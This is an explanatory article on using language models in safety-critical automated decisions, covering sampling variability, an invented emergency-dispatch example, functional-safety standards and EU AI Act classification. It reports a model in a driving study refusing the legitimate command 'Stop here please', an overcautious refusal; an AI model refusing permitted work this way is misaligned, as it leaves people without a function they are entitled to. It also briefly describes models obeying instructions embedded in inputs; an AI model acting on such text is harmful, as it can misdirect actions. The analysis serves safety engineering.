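# Language models in safety-critical decisions: classifying criticality, reviewing outputs and explaining what was decided

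## Language models in automated decisions: the terms and a worked example

A language model is a neural network trained on text to produce output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most people know language models as chatbots, where a person reads the answer and decides what to do. Organisations also connect them to software that acts on the answer directly, which may send an ambulance, refuse a benefit claim, move a patient up a waiting list or change a setting on a machine. A wrong answer can then hurt somebody before anyone has read it. Engineers and regulators therefore ask how much harm a failure could do and who checks the output before it takes effect. After a failure, they also ask why the system acted as it did, which is often harder to answer.

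### How a language model produces an output

The model works from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, it calculates a score for every token in that vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Software called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text. The calculation then repeats for the next token.

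*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a customer-service case with four possible next tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The tokens' scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which at temperature 1 become probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, so it looks up the order every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one run in five escalates the case instead. The probability of looking up the order rises to 86.9% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at temperature 2, although the scores stay the same.

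The 63.7% is the probability of a token given the text before it. It should not be read as a measure of how often looking up the order is the right thing to do, which nobody has measured.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Sampling is the obvious reason that the same text can produce different outputs, and operators can control it. The random numbers come from an algorithm that starts from a number called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model with the same seed, text and arithmetic must produce the same output. At each step, both copies compute the same probabilities and draw the same random number, so they add the same token and their texts stay identical. Operators can also set the temperature to zero. The formula divides by the temperature, so software usually treats zero as a setting for greedy decoding, which involves no random draw.

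Outputs can vary even then. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding a long list of numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A server with many users groups their requests into batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. One user's scores therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, names this varying load as the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying outputs (quoted in Willison, 2025). If two tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and all the text after it may differ.

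*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) points out that test suites commonly assume greedy decoding repeats exactly, yet the same prompt can produce different outputs when it is run alone and in a batch. An organisation that tests its messages one at a time has therefore not tested how the system will handle them in batches on a busy evening.

How much the effect matters depends on the case. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites measurements in which accuracy on the same test changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. Those results come from particular models and tests, so a change that large can't be assumed for a simple two-way label. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined token probabilities across several processors and models, and found that the variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeated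 runs should therefore give the same decision in clear cases, but may give different decisions in borderline ones.

A language model can be made to repeat its outputs exactly, but it then runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for arithmetic that does not depend on the batch, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version. This method would not help if the provider had since replaced the model.

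### An invented emergency service

This example uses a hypothetical emergency service, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The service receives 1,000 messages a day, of which 100 are life-threatening. A language model labels each message urgent or non-urgent, and software dispatches help based on the label. The model labels 2% of the life-threatening messages non-urgent and raises no false alarms.

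| | Labelled urgent | Labelled non-urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Not life-threatening | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The model labels 998 of 1,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 99.8%. However, it catches 98% of the messages from people in mortal danger, so two of these people a day get no help. A reviewer looking for those two among the messages labelled non-urgent would find, on average, one miss in 451. The example generously assumes that the model raises no false alarms. A real service could probably catch more of the dangerous cases by labelling more messages urgent, but this would lead to needless dispatches.

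The input in this example is the message "My father's speech has gone strange and he keeps dropping his cup." Software inserts it into a prompt, which is the full text sent to the model and includes a standing instruction to answer "urgent" or "non-urgent". The model calculates its scores, and the decoder emits a few tokens. A parser, an ordinary program, searches those tokens for one of the two labels. A rule then turns the label into an action, dispatching an ambulance for "urgent" and nobody for "non-urgent". The effect is whether the father reaches a hospital in time.

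Downstream processing is whatever software or staff do with the model's output. Suppose the model writes "This sounds serious" without giving either label. Somebody must have decided beforehand whether the software then tries again, alerts a person or falls back on "non-urgent". Hydari and Iqbal count such parsing rules and fallbacks as a source of variation separate from token sampling.

The rule that turns the model's probabilities into a decision also matters, even when the model and its probabilities stay the same. Suppose that, given the father's message, the model assigns 60% to "urgent" and 40% to "non-urgent", with each label a single token. Greedy decoding always picks "urgent", so an ambulance goes. Sampling at temperature 1 picks "non-urgent" in four runs out of ten on average, and in those runs no ambulance goes. A third rule could dispatch an ambulance whenever the probability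 of "urgent" is at least 20%, whichever label is picked, so an ambulance would go every time.

The messages behind the 2% miss rate may be ones that the model gets wrong on every run, or borderline ones that it gets wrong only on some runs. Running each message twice would catch some of the borderline misses but none of the consistent ones, so an operator cannot tell from the miss rate alone how to lower it.

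### What the terms mean

Criticality is the severity of the harm that a system's failure can cause, as graded by a standard or a law. Engineers use safety integrity levels, which state how reliably a protective function must work, and the EU's AI Act has a category of high-risk AI systems. Criticality depends on what the system is used for. If the emergency service's model sorted restaurant reviews instead, with the same 2% miss rate, its errors would cause too little harm to need grading.

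An automated decision is one that affects a person or a physical process without a human judging the individual case. People wrote the prompt, chose the rule and approved the design, but none of them looked at the father's message, so dispatching the ambulance is an automated decision.

Human review means that a person examines an individual output and has the information, time and authority to change it before it takes effect. A dispatcher who sees the label but not the message lacks the information, and one with four seconds per message lacks the time. A supervisor who reads a sample of yesterday's labels is doing something useful, but it isn't human review in this sense because the decisions about sending ambulances have already taken effect.

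An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output for a particular input. In a small decision tree, anyone can read off the branch that the case followed. A language model is too complex for that, so people need secondary methods to explain it (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025, *Explainability of Large Language Models*). A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the output, not just plausible ones. A model can write out its reasoning when asked, but Atakishiyev and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether that reasoning is faithful to its answer.

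Traceability is the ability to follow a decision back to its input, model version, settings, sources and the people responsible. It lets someone attempt a replay, which means running the recorded input through the same model and settings to see whether they produce the same output.

A system can have either explanation or traceability without the other, though people often confuse the two. If the emergency service stores the father's message, the full prompt, the model version, the temperature, the label and the time, an investigator can establish what happened step by step and still not know why the label was "non-urgent". If the service instead keeps no log, but the model adds a short reason to each label, such as "no injury mentioned", the family has a reason, which may be the true one. But nobody can show which version of the model wrote it, or under what instructions.

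### Controlling equipment, deciding about people, drafting text

A language model controls equipment when its output becomes a command to a machine, such as one to close a valve or change the rate of a pump. Any harm is physical and can follow within seconds. A model decides about people when its output determines what someone gets, such as a benefit, a place in a queue or an ambulance. The harm usually comes from withholding something, and the person affected may never learn that a model was involved. The emergency service falls mainly into this second category, although its software also sets vehicles moving.

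When a language model only drafts text, the decision stays with the person who reads the draft. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of risks from the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), states that a language model helped translate it into English and that the text was "proofread and verified" before publication. If nobody reads the draft, the decision no longer stays with a person. A clerk who forwards drafted refusals unread, for example, is letting the model decide about people. Drafted program code becomes a command as soon as other software executes it, and Alt and colleagues advise reviewing such output first.

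### The BSI catalogue

BSI set up a centre for artificial intelligence in 2019, reasoning that standards for conventional IT do not transfer directly to AI systems and that auditors need test criteria designed for AI. Its catalogue for companies and public authorities first appeared in May 2023. The revised edition of January 2025 lists 28 risks and 20 countermeasures. Nine of the risks arise in proper use, without any ill intent, and several of these apply directly to the emergency service.

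A language model does not distinguish instructions from other text. Alt and colleagues describe a model that is supposed to summarise a web page but instead follows an instruction on it. Emergency messages contain many imperatives. A caller who writes "Ignore what I said about the smoke, now my chest hurts" wants to correct an earlier report, but the model may read "Ignore" as an instruction to disregard the whole message. This is more dangerous when the application can act without human approval, as the dispatch software can.

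Lack of reproducibility and explainability is listed as a single entry. Outputs are harder to trace and control because random components make them vary and nobody can see into the model's workings. It helps to consider the two problems separately when choosing a remedy. For example, the emergency service could make outputs exactly repeatable and get "non-urgent" for the father's message every time, but still not know why.

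The catalogue also lists automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence against it. Alt and colleagues attribute it to how convincingly the models write, but that can hardly explain it when the output is a single word. In the emergency service, the more likely cause is the model's past accuracy, because a dispatcher who has seen 450 correct "non-urgent" labels in a row has little reason to doubt the next.

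Risk numbers differ between editions, so readers who see a risk cited by number should check which edition is meant. Automation bias was R7 in the 2024 edition and is now R8, and R7 is now reproducibility and explainability. The risk that a model reads text as instructions used to have its own number and now falls under R3, incorrect responses to inputs.

Alt and colleagues use "should" for what they strongly advise and "can" for what is optional. Users *should* review outputs with potentially critical implications before using them further. Operators *can* require a user's explicit consent for critical actions and log internal calls and information flows in detail. An emergency service could therefore follow all the "should" advice on these points without keeping a detailed log.

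For automation bias, the catalogue's table of risks and countermeasures lists only explainability methods and informing users about the risks. It does not list logging as a countermeasure for the lack of reproducibility and explainability. Alt and colleagues say the table is not exhaustive, and they offer the catalogue as a basis for each organisation's own risk analysis, which must determine how critical the particular use is.

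## How engineering standards grade criticality

Long before language models existed, engineers graded machines, vehicles and aircraft by the harm a failure could do. Most of their grades come from functional safety, the discipline concerned with whether protective functions work when needed. Its basic standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508. *AI at work* (2021) traces several narrower standards to it, including ISO 13849 for machinery and IEC 61511 for the process industry.

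Engineers grade a safety function by the harm it is there to prevent, whatever technology it uses. On a steam boiler, for example, one safety function shuts off the burner when the pressure gets dangerously high. Its grade depends on how much harm an explosion would do, because the boiler could explode if the function failed.

### Severity, exposure and avoidance

ISO 13849 has one of the simplest grading methods. An engineer answers three questions about a hazard, each with two possible answers. *Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* (2025) gives examples. Severity is slight if the injury normally heals and serious if it does not, as with amputation or death. Exposure is frequent if an operator enters the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, and seldom if someone has to step in once a month. Avoidance is possible if, say, the machine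 moves slowly enough for a person to get clear, and otherwise scarcely possible.

The answers lead through a branching diagram, the risk graph, to one of five required performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e. In effect, the level starts at a and rises two steps if the harm is serious, one if exposure is frequent and one if the person can hardly avoid the harm. A serious hazard that workers rarely meet and can easily avoid requires level c, as does a slight one that they meet all day and can hardly avoid. Each level limits dangerous failures per hour, and the limit at level e is 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million hours.

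The machinery standard was not written for ambulance services, but its graph is easy to apply to the emergency service. The harm is death, and a person waiting for an ambulance cannot tell that nobody has sent one. The graph therefore gives level d, or level e if the exposure counts as frequent.

IEC 61508 offers a similar graph and a direct calculation. Suppose the boiler would reach a dangerous pressure once every two years if nothing stopped it, and the tolerable rate is one explosion in 10,000 years. The cut-out may then fail at most 10⁻⁴ / 0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁴ of the times it has to act, or one in 5,000.

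*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) applies the three factors to language models. The impact of a wrong output corresponds to severity, the model's autonomy to the chance of avoiding harm, and the scale of use to exposure. The last match is imperfect because exposure in the machinery standard describes a worker near a machine, whereas a language model that serves a whole region can repeat one mistake for everyone who words a message the same way.

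### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 has two sets of limits for its four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The per-demand column is for functions needed no more than once a year, and the hourly column is for those needed more often or continuously. At one demand a year, where the two columns meet, a function that fails on one demand in ten fails about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, because a year has 8,760 hours. The boiler cut-out acts once every two years and is allowed to fail on at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ of demands, so it needs SIL 3.

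Cars, aircraft and medical devices each have their own letter grades for criticality. The strictest grade is D for cars, A for aircraft and C for medical devices.

In ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, engineers score severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that a driver could hardly prevent the accident. Adding the three scores reproduces the standard's table of results. A total of 10 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gets QM, for quality management, and needs no special safety measures. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the level determines whether the standard marks each software development method as highly recommended, recommended or neutral.

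DO-178C grades airborne software by what its failure would do to the aircraft, from E (no effect) to A (catastrophic). Developers must meet 26 objectives at level D, 62 at C, 69 at B and 71 at A. The standard sets no failure rate for the software at any level. IEC 62304 puts medical software in class A if it cannot injure anyone, B if it could cause a minor injury, and C if it could cause a serious injury or death. Assessors must assume that the software will fail, and can lower the class only by citing protection outside the software.

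### The emergency service measured against SIL 1

IEC 61508 is a useful yardstick for software that reads messages and sends ambulances, though the standard is mainly about equipment such as boilers and presses, and whether it covers such software is debatable. The service misses 2 life-threatening messages in 24 hours, which is about 0.083 dangerous failures an hour. SIL 1, the lowest level, allows at most 10⁻⁵ an hour, so the service's failure rate is about 8,300 times the limit.

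The table's hourly column applies to the emergency service because it gets 100 life-threatening messages a day, even though the model's 2% miss rate would fall within SIL 1 if measured per demand. A boiler cut-out that is needed once a year and fails 2% of the time allows an explosion every 50 years on average. In the emergency service, the same failure rate leaves 730 people a year without help. To stay within 10⁻⁵ an hour, the service could miss only one life-threatening message in about 11 years, or roughly one in 417,000.

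This calculation excludes false alarms because sending an ambulance to someone who is well is not in itself a dangerous failure, though it can lead to one if the next caller has to wait.

### Why a low failure rate would not earn a SIL

Even if a vendor produced a model that missed one message in 417,000, the model would not have a SIL, because the hourly limits are mainly a tool for hardware. Relays and valves wear out at random, and engineers can use data from large numbers of similar parts to estimate how often they fail. A wrong label is a systematic failure, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) defines, following IEC 61508, as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can remove. Much of the current discussion starts from this technical report, usually cited as TR 5469.

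IEC 61508 relies on how people build the software to guard against systematic failures. Developers have to specify what the software should do, check the design against the specification, test the code and document each step. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) counts more than 50 documentation requirements for software under part 3 of the standard. A language model has no such specification. Its behaviour comes from training data, and nobody can point to the line of code that decides what happens when a caller mentions a dropped cup.

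This matters even when the measured rate is good, because the rate holds only for the mix of messages in the measurement. A heatwave or a new group of callers with a different first language could change it overnight without any fault in the system. IEC 61508 accepts operating history as evidence for components that are "proven in use", but only where the component has a narrow, specified function and the history comes from comparable conditions. A general-purpose model whose provider keeps changing it falls far short of both requirements.

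### How much testing a failure rate needs

Even the rate itself is hard to establish. Suppose a model makes a dangerous error with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no error in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a model handles 300 life-threatening messages without a miss, the testers can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 1%.

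The same rule works for hours of operation. To show a rate below 10⁻⁵ an hour, the service must run for 3 / 10⁻⁵ = 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure. If one occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 and the required time rises to 54 years. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ an hour, the upper limit of SIL 4, would take 34,000 years without a dangerous failure.

The service could avoid waiting that long by running the model on recorded messages. Thirty-four years of traffic contains about 1.25 million life-threatening messages, which a model could process in two weeks at one a second. Collecting that many is difficult because the service receives only 36,500 a year, and each one needs a reliable record of whether the person really was in danger. Invented messages can't replace them, since the bound holds only if the test messages come from the same mix as the real ones.

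### What a model update does to the evidence

The bound applies only to the version that the testers ran. If the provider replaces the model once a year, the service can accumulate at most 8,760 failure-free hours before the count restarts. That gives a bound of 3 / 8,760, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is 34 times the SIL 1 limit. ISO/IEC says more generally that continuous improvement of a model undermines its validation, because the behaviour moves away from what engineers tested.

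Even a minor update to a model can have large effects, so the updated version can't be assumed to behave the same way. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, cite earlier work in which further training on seemingly harmless data changed a model's behaviour in unintended ways. They also point out that a company using somebody else's general-purpose model has no say over its training. The company can ask the provider to keep one version unchanged, so that existing evidence about that version still applies for as long as the provider is willing to run it.

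*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical way to decide whether the old version's record should count for anything. It defines reliability as the probability that a model gets through a given number of future tasks without failing, under a stated operational profile, which is the mix of inputs that users actually send rather than the mix in a benchmark. The method lets assessors include earlier knowledge, and it uses a set of starting assumptions where they cannot agree on one.

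A simplified case shows how much the starting assumption can matter. Suppose an old version of a model handled 9,000 life-threatening messages without a miss, and the updated version has handled 1,000 without a miss. An assessor wants to know the chance that the updated version will also handle the next 1,000 without a miss. If the assessor starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely and ignores the old version, the chance is 1,001 / 2,001, or about 50%. If the assessor counts the old version's record in full, it is 10,001 / 11,001, or about 91%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues would report the range, which is honest but may not be much help to a manager deciding whether to switch on the new version.

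Earlier statistical methods are less suited to rare failures. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an approach by Miller at Anthropic that puts confidence intervals around benchmark scores by treating the average as normally distributed. When there are no failures, the usual interval of this type shrinks to zero width, which would imply perfect certainty in the case that matters here. The newer method, however, assumes that the model handles every task in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier ones. The emergency service could meet that condition, but an assistant that talks to a dispatcher all night could not.

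For systems that take several actions in a row, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests measuring how often the system takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. These measurements could inform a functional-safety analysis but would not replace one.

### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

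TR 5469 does not add another scale of harm. ISO/IEC instead sorts AI by where it sits in relation to the safety function and by how well engineers can justify trusting it. There are six usage levels. The examples in this table are invented:

| Level | Where the AI is | Example with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-relevant system, where it can make automated decisions | Labels messages, and software dispatches on the label |
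| A2 | In the safety-relevant system, but without automated decisions | Helps to diagnose faults in the system |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | Drafts code for an automatic cut-out |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | Drafts code for a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | Adjusts a boiler's burner, and so affects how often the cut-out has to act |
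| D | Outside the safety function and walled off from it | Answers questions on the operator's website |

The emergency service is at A1 if its dispatch software counts as a safety-relevant system. If a dispatcher made every decision and the model only offered suggestions, the natural reading would be A2, though the real effect might be closer to A1 if the dispatcher always agreed.

The technology classes run from I to III. The final ISO/IEC draft (2023) describes Class I as AI that engineers can develop and review using existing functional safety standards. Class II is AI that those standards do not fully cover, but for which engineers can still name the properties it needs and the methods that would achieve them. Class III is AI for which engineers cannot name such properties and methods.

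A language model is clearly not in Class I. Whether it belongs in Class II or Class III depends on the task. If a company trained its own model to give one of two labels, an engineer could write down the required properties (a maximum miss rate, the same answer on repeated runs, a defined response to unreadable input) and propose tests for each, which supports putting the model in Class II. With a hosted general-purpose model, the engineer can list the same properties but can do little to achieve them because the provider controls the training, so Class III seems the safer assumption.

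### Language models that control a car

Feakins and colleagues, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, studied the use of language models to turn a driver's spoken request into a command for the car. They used Talk2Drive, an existing open-source system in which the Whisper speech recogniser transcribes the request and a language model chooses the script that operates the vehicle. The team spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each for a motorway, an intersection and a car park, and repeated this with four models.

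| Model | Mean delay, speech to command | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | not stated (17.5 s for the model alone) | 105 s | 19 of 30 |

At 100 km/h a car covers about 50 metres in 1.8 seconds and nearly 3 kilometres in 105 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reasons in intermediate steps before it answers, and Feakins and colleagues conclude that models of this type are unsuitable for the purpose. The delay is a kind of problem that engineers already deal with under ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle function performs poorly without having a fault.

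The last column shows how often each model chose the same script as a simple keyword rule, but the rule isn't always right. For "Please speed up", the rule and all four models chose a lane change to the left. Feakins and colleagues state that agreeing with the rule doesn't make a choice correct, so the column doesn't show which models are safer.

When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request, while the keyword rule and the other three models selected a stop. In another run, the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", but the speech recogniser returned empty text, and Claude Opus 4.5 issued a command to change lanes to the left.

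Feakins and colleagues treat the refusal as a failure of value alignment. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, describes value alignment as agreement between a system's behaviour and human values and intent. Providers train models to refuse some requests, and here that training interfered with a safety function. The lane change in response to an empty text looks more like ordinary bad engineering, because a few lines of code could have kept the empty text from reaching the model.

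Thirty commands are enough to show that such failures happen but too few to show how often, and Feakins and colleagues claim no more than that. By the rule of three, even 30 commands without a failure would only have given an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate. Their safety argument, a structured chain of claims and evidence about delayed steering, is still incomplete on both delay and alignment.

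### Language models that assign the grades

*Empirical Evaluation of Reasoning LLMs in Machinery Functional Safety Risk Assessment* tested a different use, in which the language model reads a description of a hazard and assigns the required performance level itself. Engineers would use the model this way while designing a machine, so a wrong answer would not cause immediate harm. But if the model grades a hazard too low, the machine may leave the factory with a guard that is too weak.

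The experiment covered six models: Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek Reasoner. Each received two sets of 100 hazard descriptions. The first set used the standard's own wording for severity, exposure and avoidance. For the second, a safety engineer described hazards in ordinary workshop language, such as "repetitive short stops near a moving transmission". Of the six kinds of prompt, some gave only the description, some asked for step-by-step reasoning, some included the rules of the risk graph, and some added similar cases from a database. Each combination ran five times, with random sampling off where the provider allowed it.

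On the first set, every model was most accurate when the prompt included the rules. The paper reports accuracy with these prompts as at least 92% in one place and at least 99% in another, without explaining the difference. When prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning without the rules, accuracy ranged from 40% (Claude Opus 4.1) to 99% (GPT-5 mini). On the second set, several models scored only 55% to 60% when given just the description, and including the rules restored most of the accuracy.

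Adding similar cases helped some models and harmed others. With the rules and retrieved cases, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini scored about 94% or above, but DeepSeek Reasoner fell to about 72%. When models also had to reason step by step, they sometimes copied a phrase from a retrieved case. If that case called avoidance "scarcely possible", the model applied the phrase to the new hazard and graded it one level too high. Over-grading costs money but is otherwise fairly harmless. Under-grading is worse, and models missed some level e hazards even in the first set when they had only the description or reasoned without guidance.

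The high scores are less impressive than they look, because once a description states the three factors and the prompt contains the rules, the model only has to look up one of eight combinations. A short ordinary program does this without error. The skilled part is judging whether a worker could get clear in time, and the reference answers take that judgement as given. The paper sensibly recommends having the model extract the three factors and conventional software calculate the level. An engineer can then check three short judgements instead of a single letter.

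The sample is also small for a safety claim, and one person wrote the entire second set. A perfect score on 100 descriptions would only show that the error rate is below about 3%. Running the same 100 five times doesn't lower that limit, because the repeats aren't new cases. Even with sampling off, results varied by 3 to 5% between runs. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) argue that people must oversee language models in safety engineering because of this kind of variability.

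### Can a language model meet the standards?

Ladkin argues that a language model that performs the safety function itself cannot meet IEC 61508. He reports that none of the people he knows who are working on the standard's third edition see any way for a deep neural network, which includes language models, to fulfil part 3. He says the quick answer is also "no" on whether program code written by a language model can meet the standards for industry, cars and aircraft. That seems right for code that nobody reviews. An engineer who specified, checked and documented generated code as thoroughly as a colleague's would have a stronger case, which Ladkin does not discuss.

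The same message also describes a way round the problem. Ladkin writes that many of those people are working on rules for networks that are "encapsulated", meaning enclosed in a conventional system that limits what they can do. ISO/IEC already includes this arrangement in TR 5469, where a safety function without AI protects equipment that an AI controls. In the boiler example, a language model could adjust the burner without anyone having to prove that the model is reliable, because the conventional cut-out would keep its SIL 3.

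The model's behaviour still matters, because the calculation for the cut-out assumed one dangerous pressure rise every two years. If the model caused one every month, a cut-out that fails on 2 × 10⁻⁴ of demands would allow an explosion about every 420 years, far more often than the tolerable rate of one every 10,000 years. Someone therefore has to limit and monitor how often the model triggers the cut-out.

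Enclosure works well for equipment with measurable limits, such as a boiler, whose pressure gauge is unaffected by the model. It is only a partial solution for decisions about people, and is much harder for the emergency service. No instrument measures whether a caller is dying, and a conventional program that could reliably tell would make the language model unnecessary. Simple rules could still catch some emergencies, for instance by always sending an ambulance when a message mentions chest pain, but they would probably miss the father with the strange speech and the dropped cup.

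The rules that Ladkin mentions will be ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it, according to the British Standards Institution. Part 1 contains requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. According to DIN's project entry for part 1, *Artificial intelligence*, developers are to use it together with the existing functional safety standards, so it will not let developers bypass those standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* was still a committee draft when its voting and comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

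TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a developer cannot claim to comply with it. Ladkin (2024), who critiqued the report in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, wrote that it is an open question how to verify and validate machine-learning subsystems in safety-critical applications.

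## How laws and regulators decide which uses are high-risk

Engineers grade how reliably a safety function must work, for example with a SIL, while lawmakers more often decide whether a use belongs in a class that carries extra duties. The EU's AI Act classifies a system as either high-risk or not, and the emergency service's model would fall in the same class whether it missed 2% or 0.02% of life-threatening messages.

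Most of the duties fall on the provider, the party that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, who uses the system under its own authority, has fewer. An emergency service that builds dispatch software around a rented language model and runs that software itself is both provider and deployer.

Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents. Article 6 of the Act has two routes into the high-risk class, one for products that already have their own safety laws and one for uses listed in Annex III.

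The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most detailed guide to both routes. The Commission released the draft for comment on 19 May 2026 and plans to adopt a final version after the consultation, so the wording could still change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

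### Products and their safety components

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, which include laws on lifts, toys, medical devices, pressure equipment and gas appliances. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks it against the law before sale.

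An AI system can be a safety component in two ways. Its provider may intend it to prevent or reduce danger, as with a camera system that stops a robot when somebody walks into its cell. Or it may have another purpose, but its failure would endanger people or property.

The European Commission illustrates this with household gas appliances. An AI system that tunes combustion to save fuel has no safety function. It is still a safety component, however the provider describes its purpose, if a fault in it could lead to carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. An AI system that only learns when the household wants heating is not a safety component if the worst a failure could do is leave people cold or with a bigger bill.

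The boiler with a language model adjusting its burner is a harder case. The model is probably a safety component if it makes the conventional cut-out act more often, because that makes an explosion more likely and the Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard. The provider could argue otherwise because the cut-out would catch the model's mistakes.

Some product laws let manufacturers skip assessment by an outside body if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU accepts as a way of meeting the law. The Commission considers that using this option does not remove an AI system from the high-risk class.

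Since the draft appeared, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has amended the Act. The definition of a safety component now specifies that a safety function is one whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text, also shows three new paragraphs in Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects such as performance, convenience and quality control, unless their failure would endanger health and safety (paragraph 1b). Under paragraph 1c, third-party assessments that a product needs only for other reasons, such as radio interference, do not count.

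The gas-appliance example has the same result under the new text. The treatment of property damage is less clear, because the definition still mentions it but paragraph 1b does not. The regulation also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules, and these requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028.

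### The uses listed in Annex III

Language models that make decisions about people mostly come under Annex III of the EU AI Act, which covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes.

Only specific uses within each area count as high-risk. The list includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness, for example, but not a company's. In a hospital, software that prioritises emergency patients is high-risk, but appointment-scheduling software isn't. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a formal legal act.

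### Four exemptions, and why profiling defeats them

A provider can exempt a system on the list if it meets at least one of four conditions in Article 6(3). Their common rationale is that such a system does not materially influence the decision. The examples here are based on those of the European Commission:

| Condition | Would normally qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the year group applied for | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" for the decision |
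| (b) Improves the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in a finished decision | Replaces the decision with a substantially different one |
| (c) Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Compares completed benefit checks for quality control | Proposes outcomes for live cases |
| (d) Preparatory task | Finds the legal provisions that a benefits clerk needs | Recommends whether to grant the benefit |

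Sorting is only sometimes a narrow procedural task. A program that files documents under "identity" or "travel" makes no judgement about the applicant. A program that scores or ranks the documents does, so the Commission does not regard that as a narrow procedural task. By the same reasoning, labelling a message "urgent" is also a judgement.

The Commission reads the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But a system that meets one of them is not separately tested for whether it is dangerous, and it can stay exempt even if some risk remains. The exemptions apply only to Annex III, so they do not cover a system that is high-risk by the product route.

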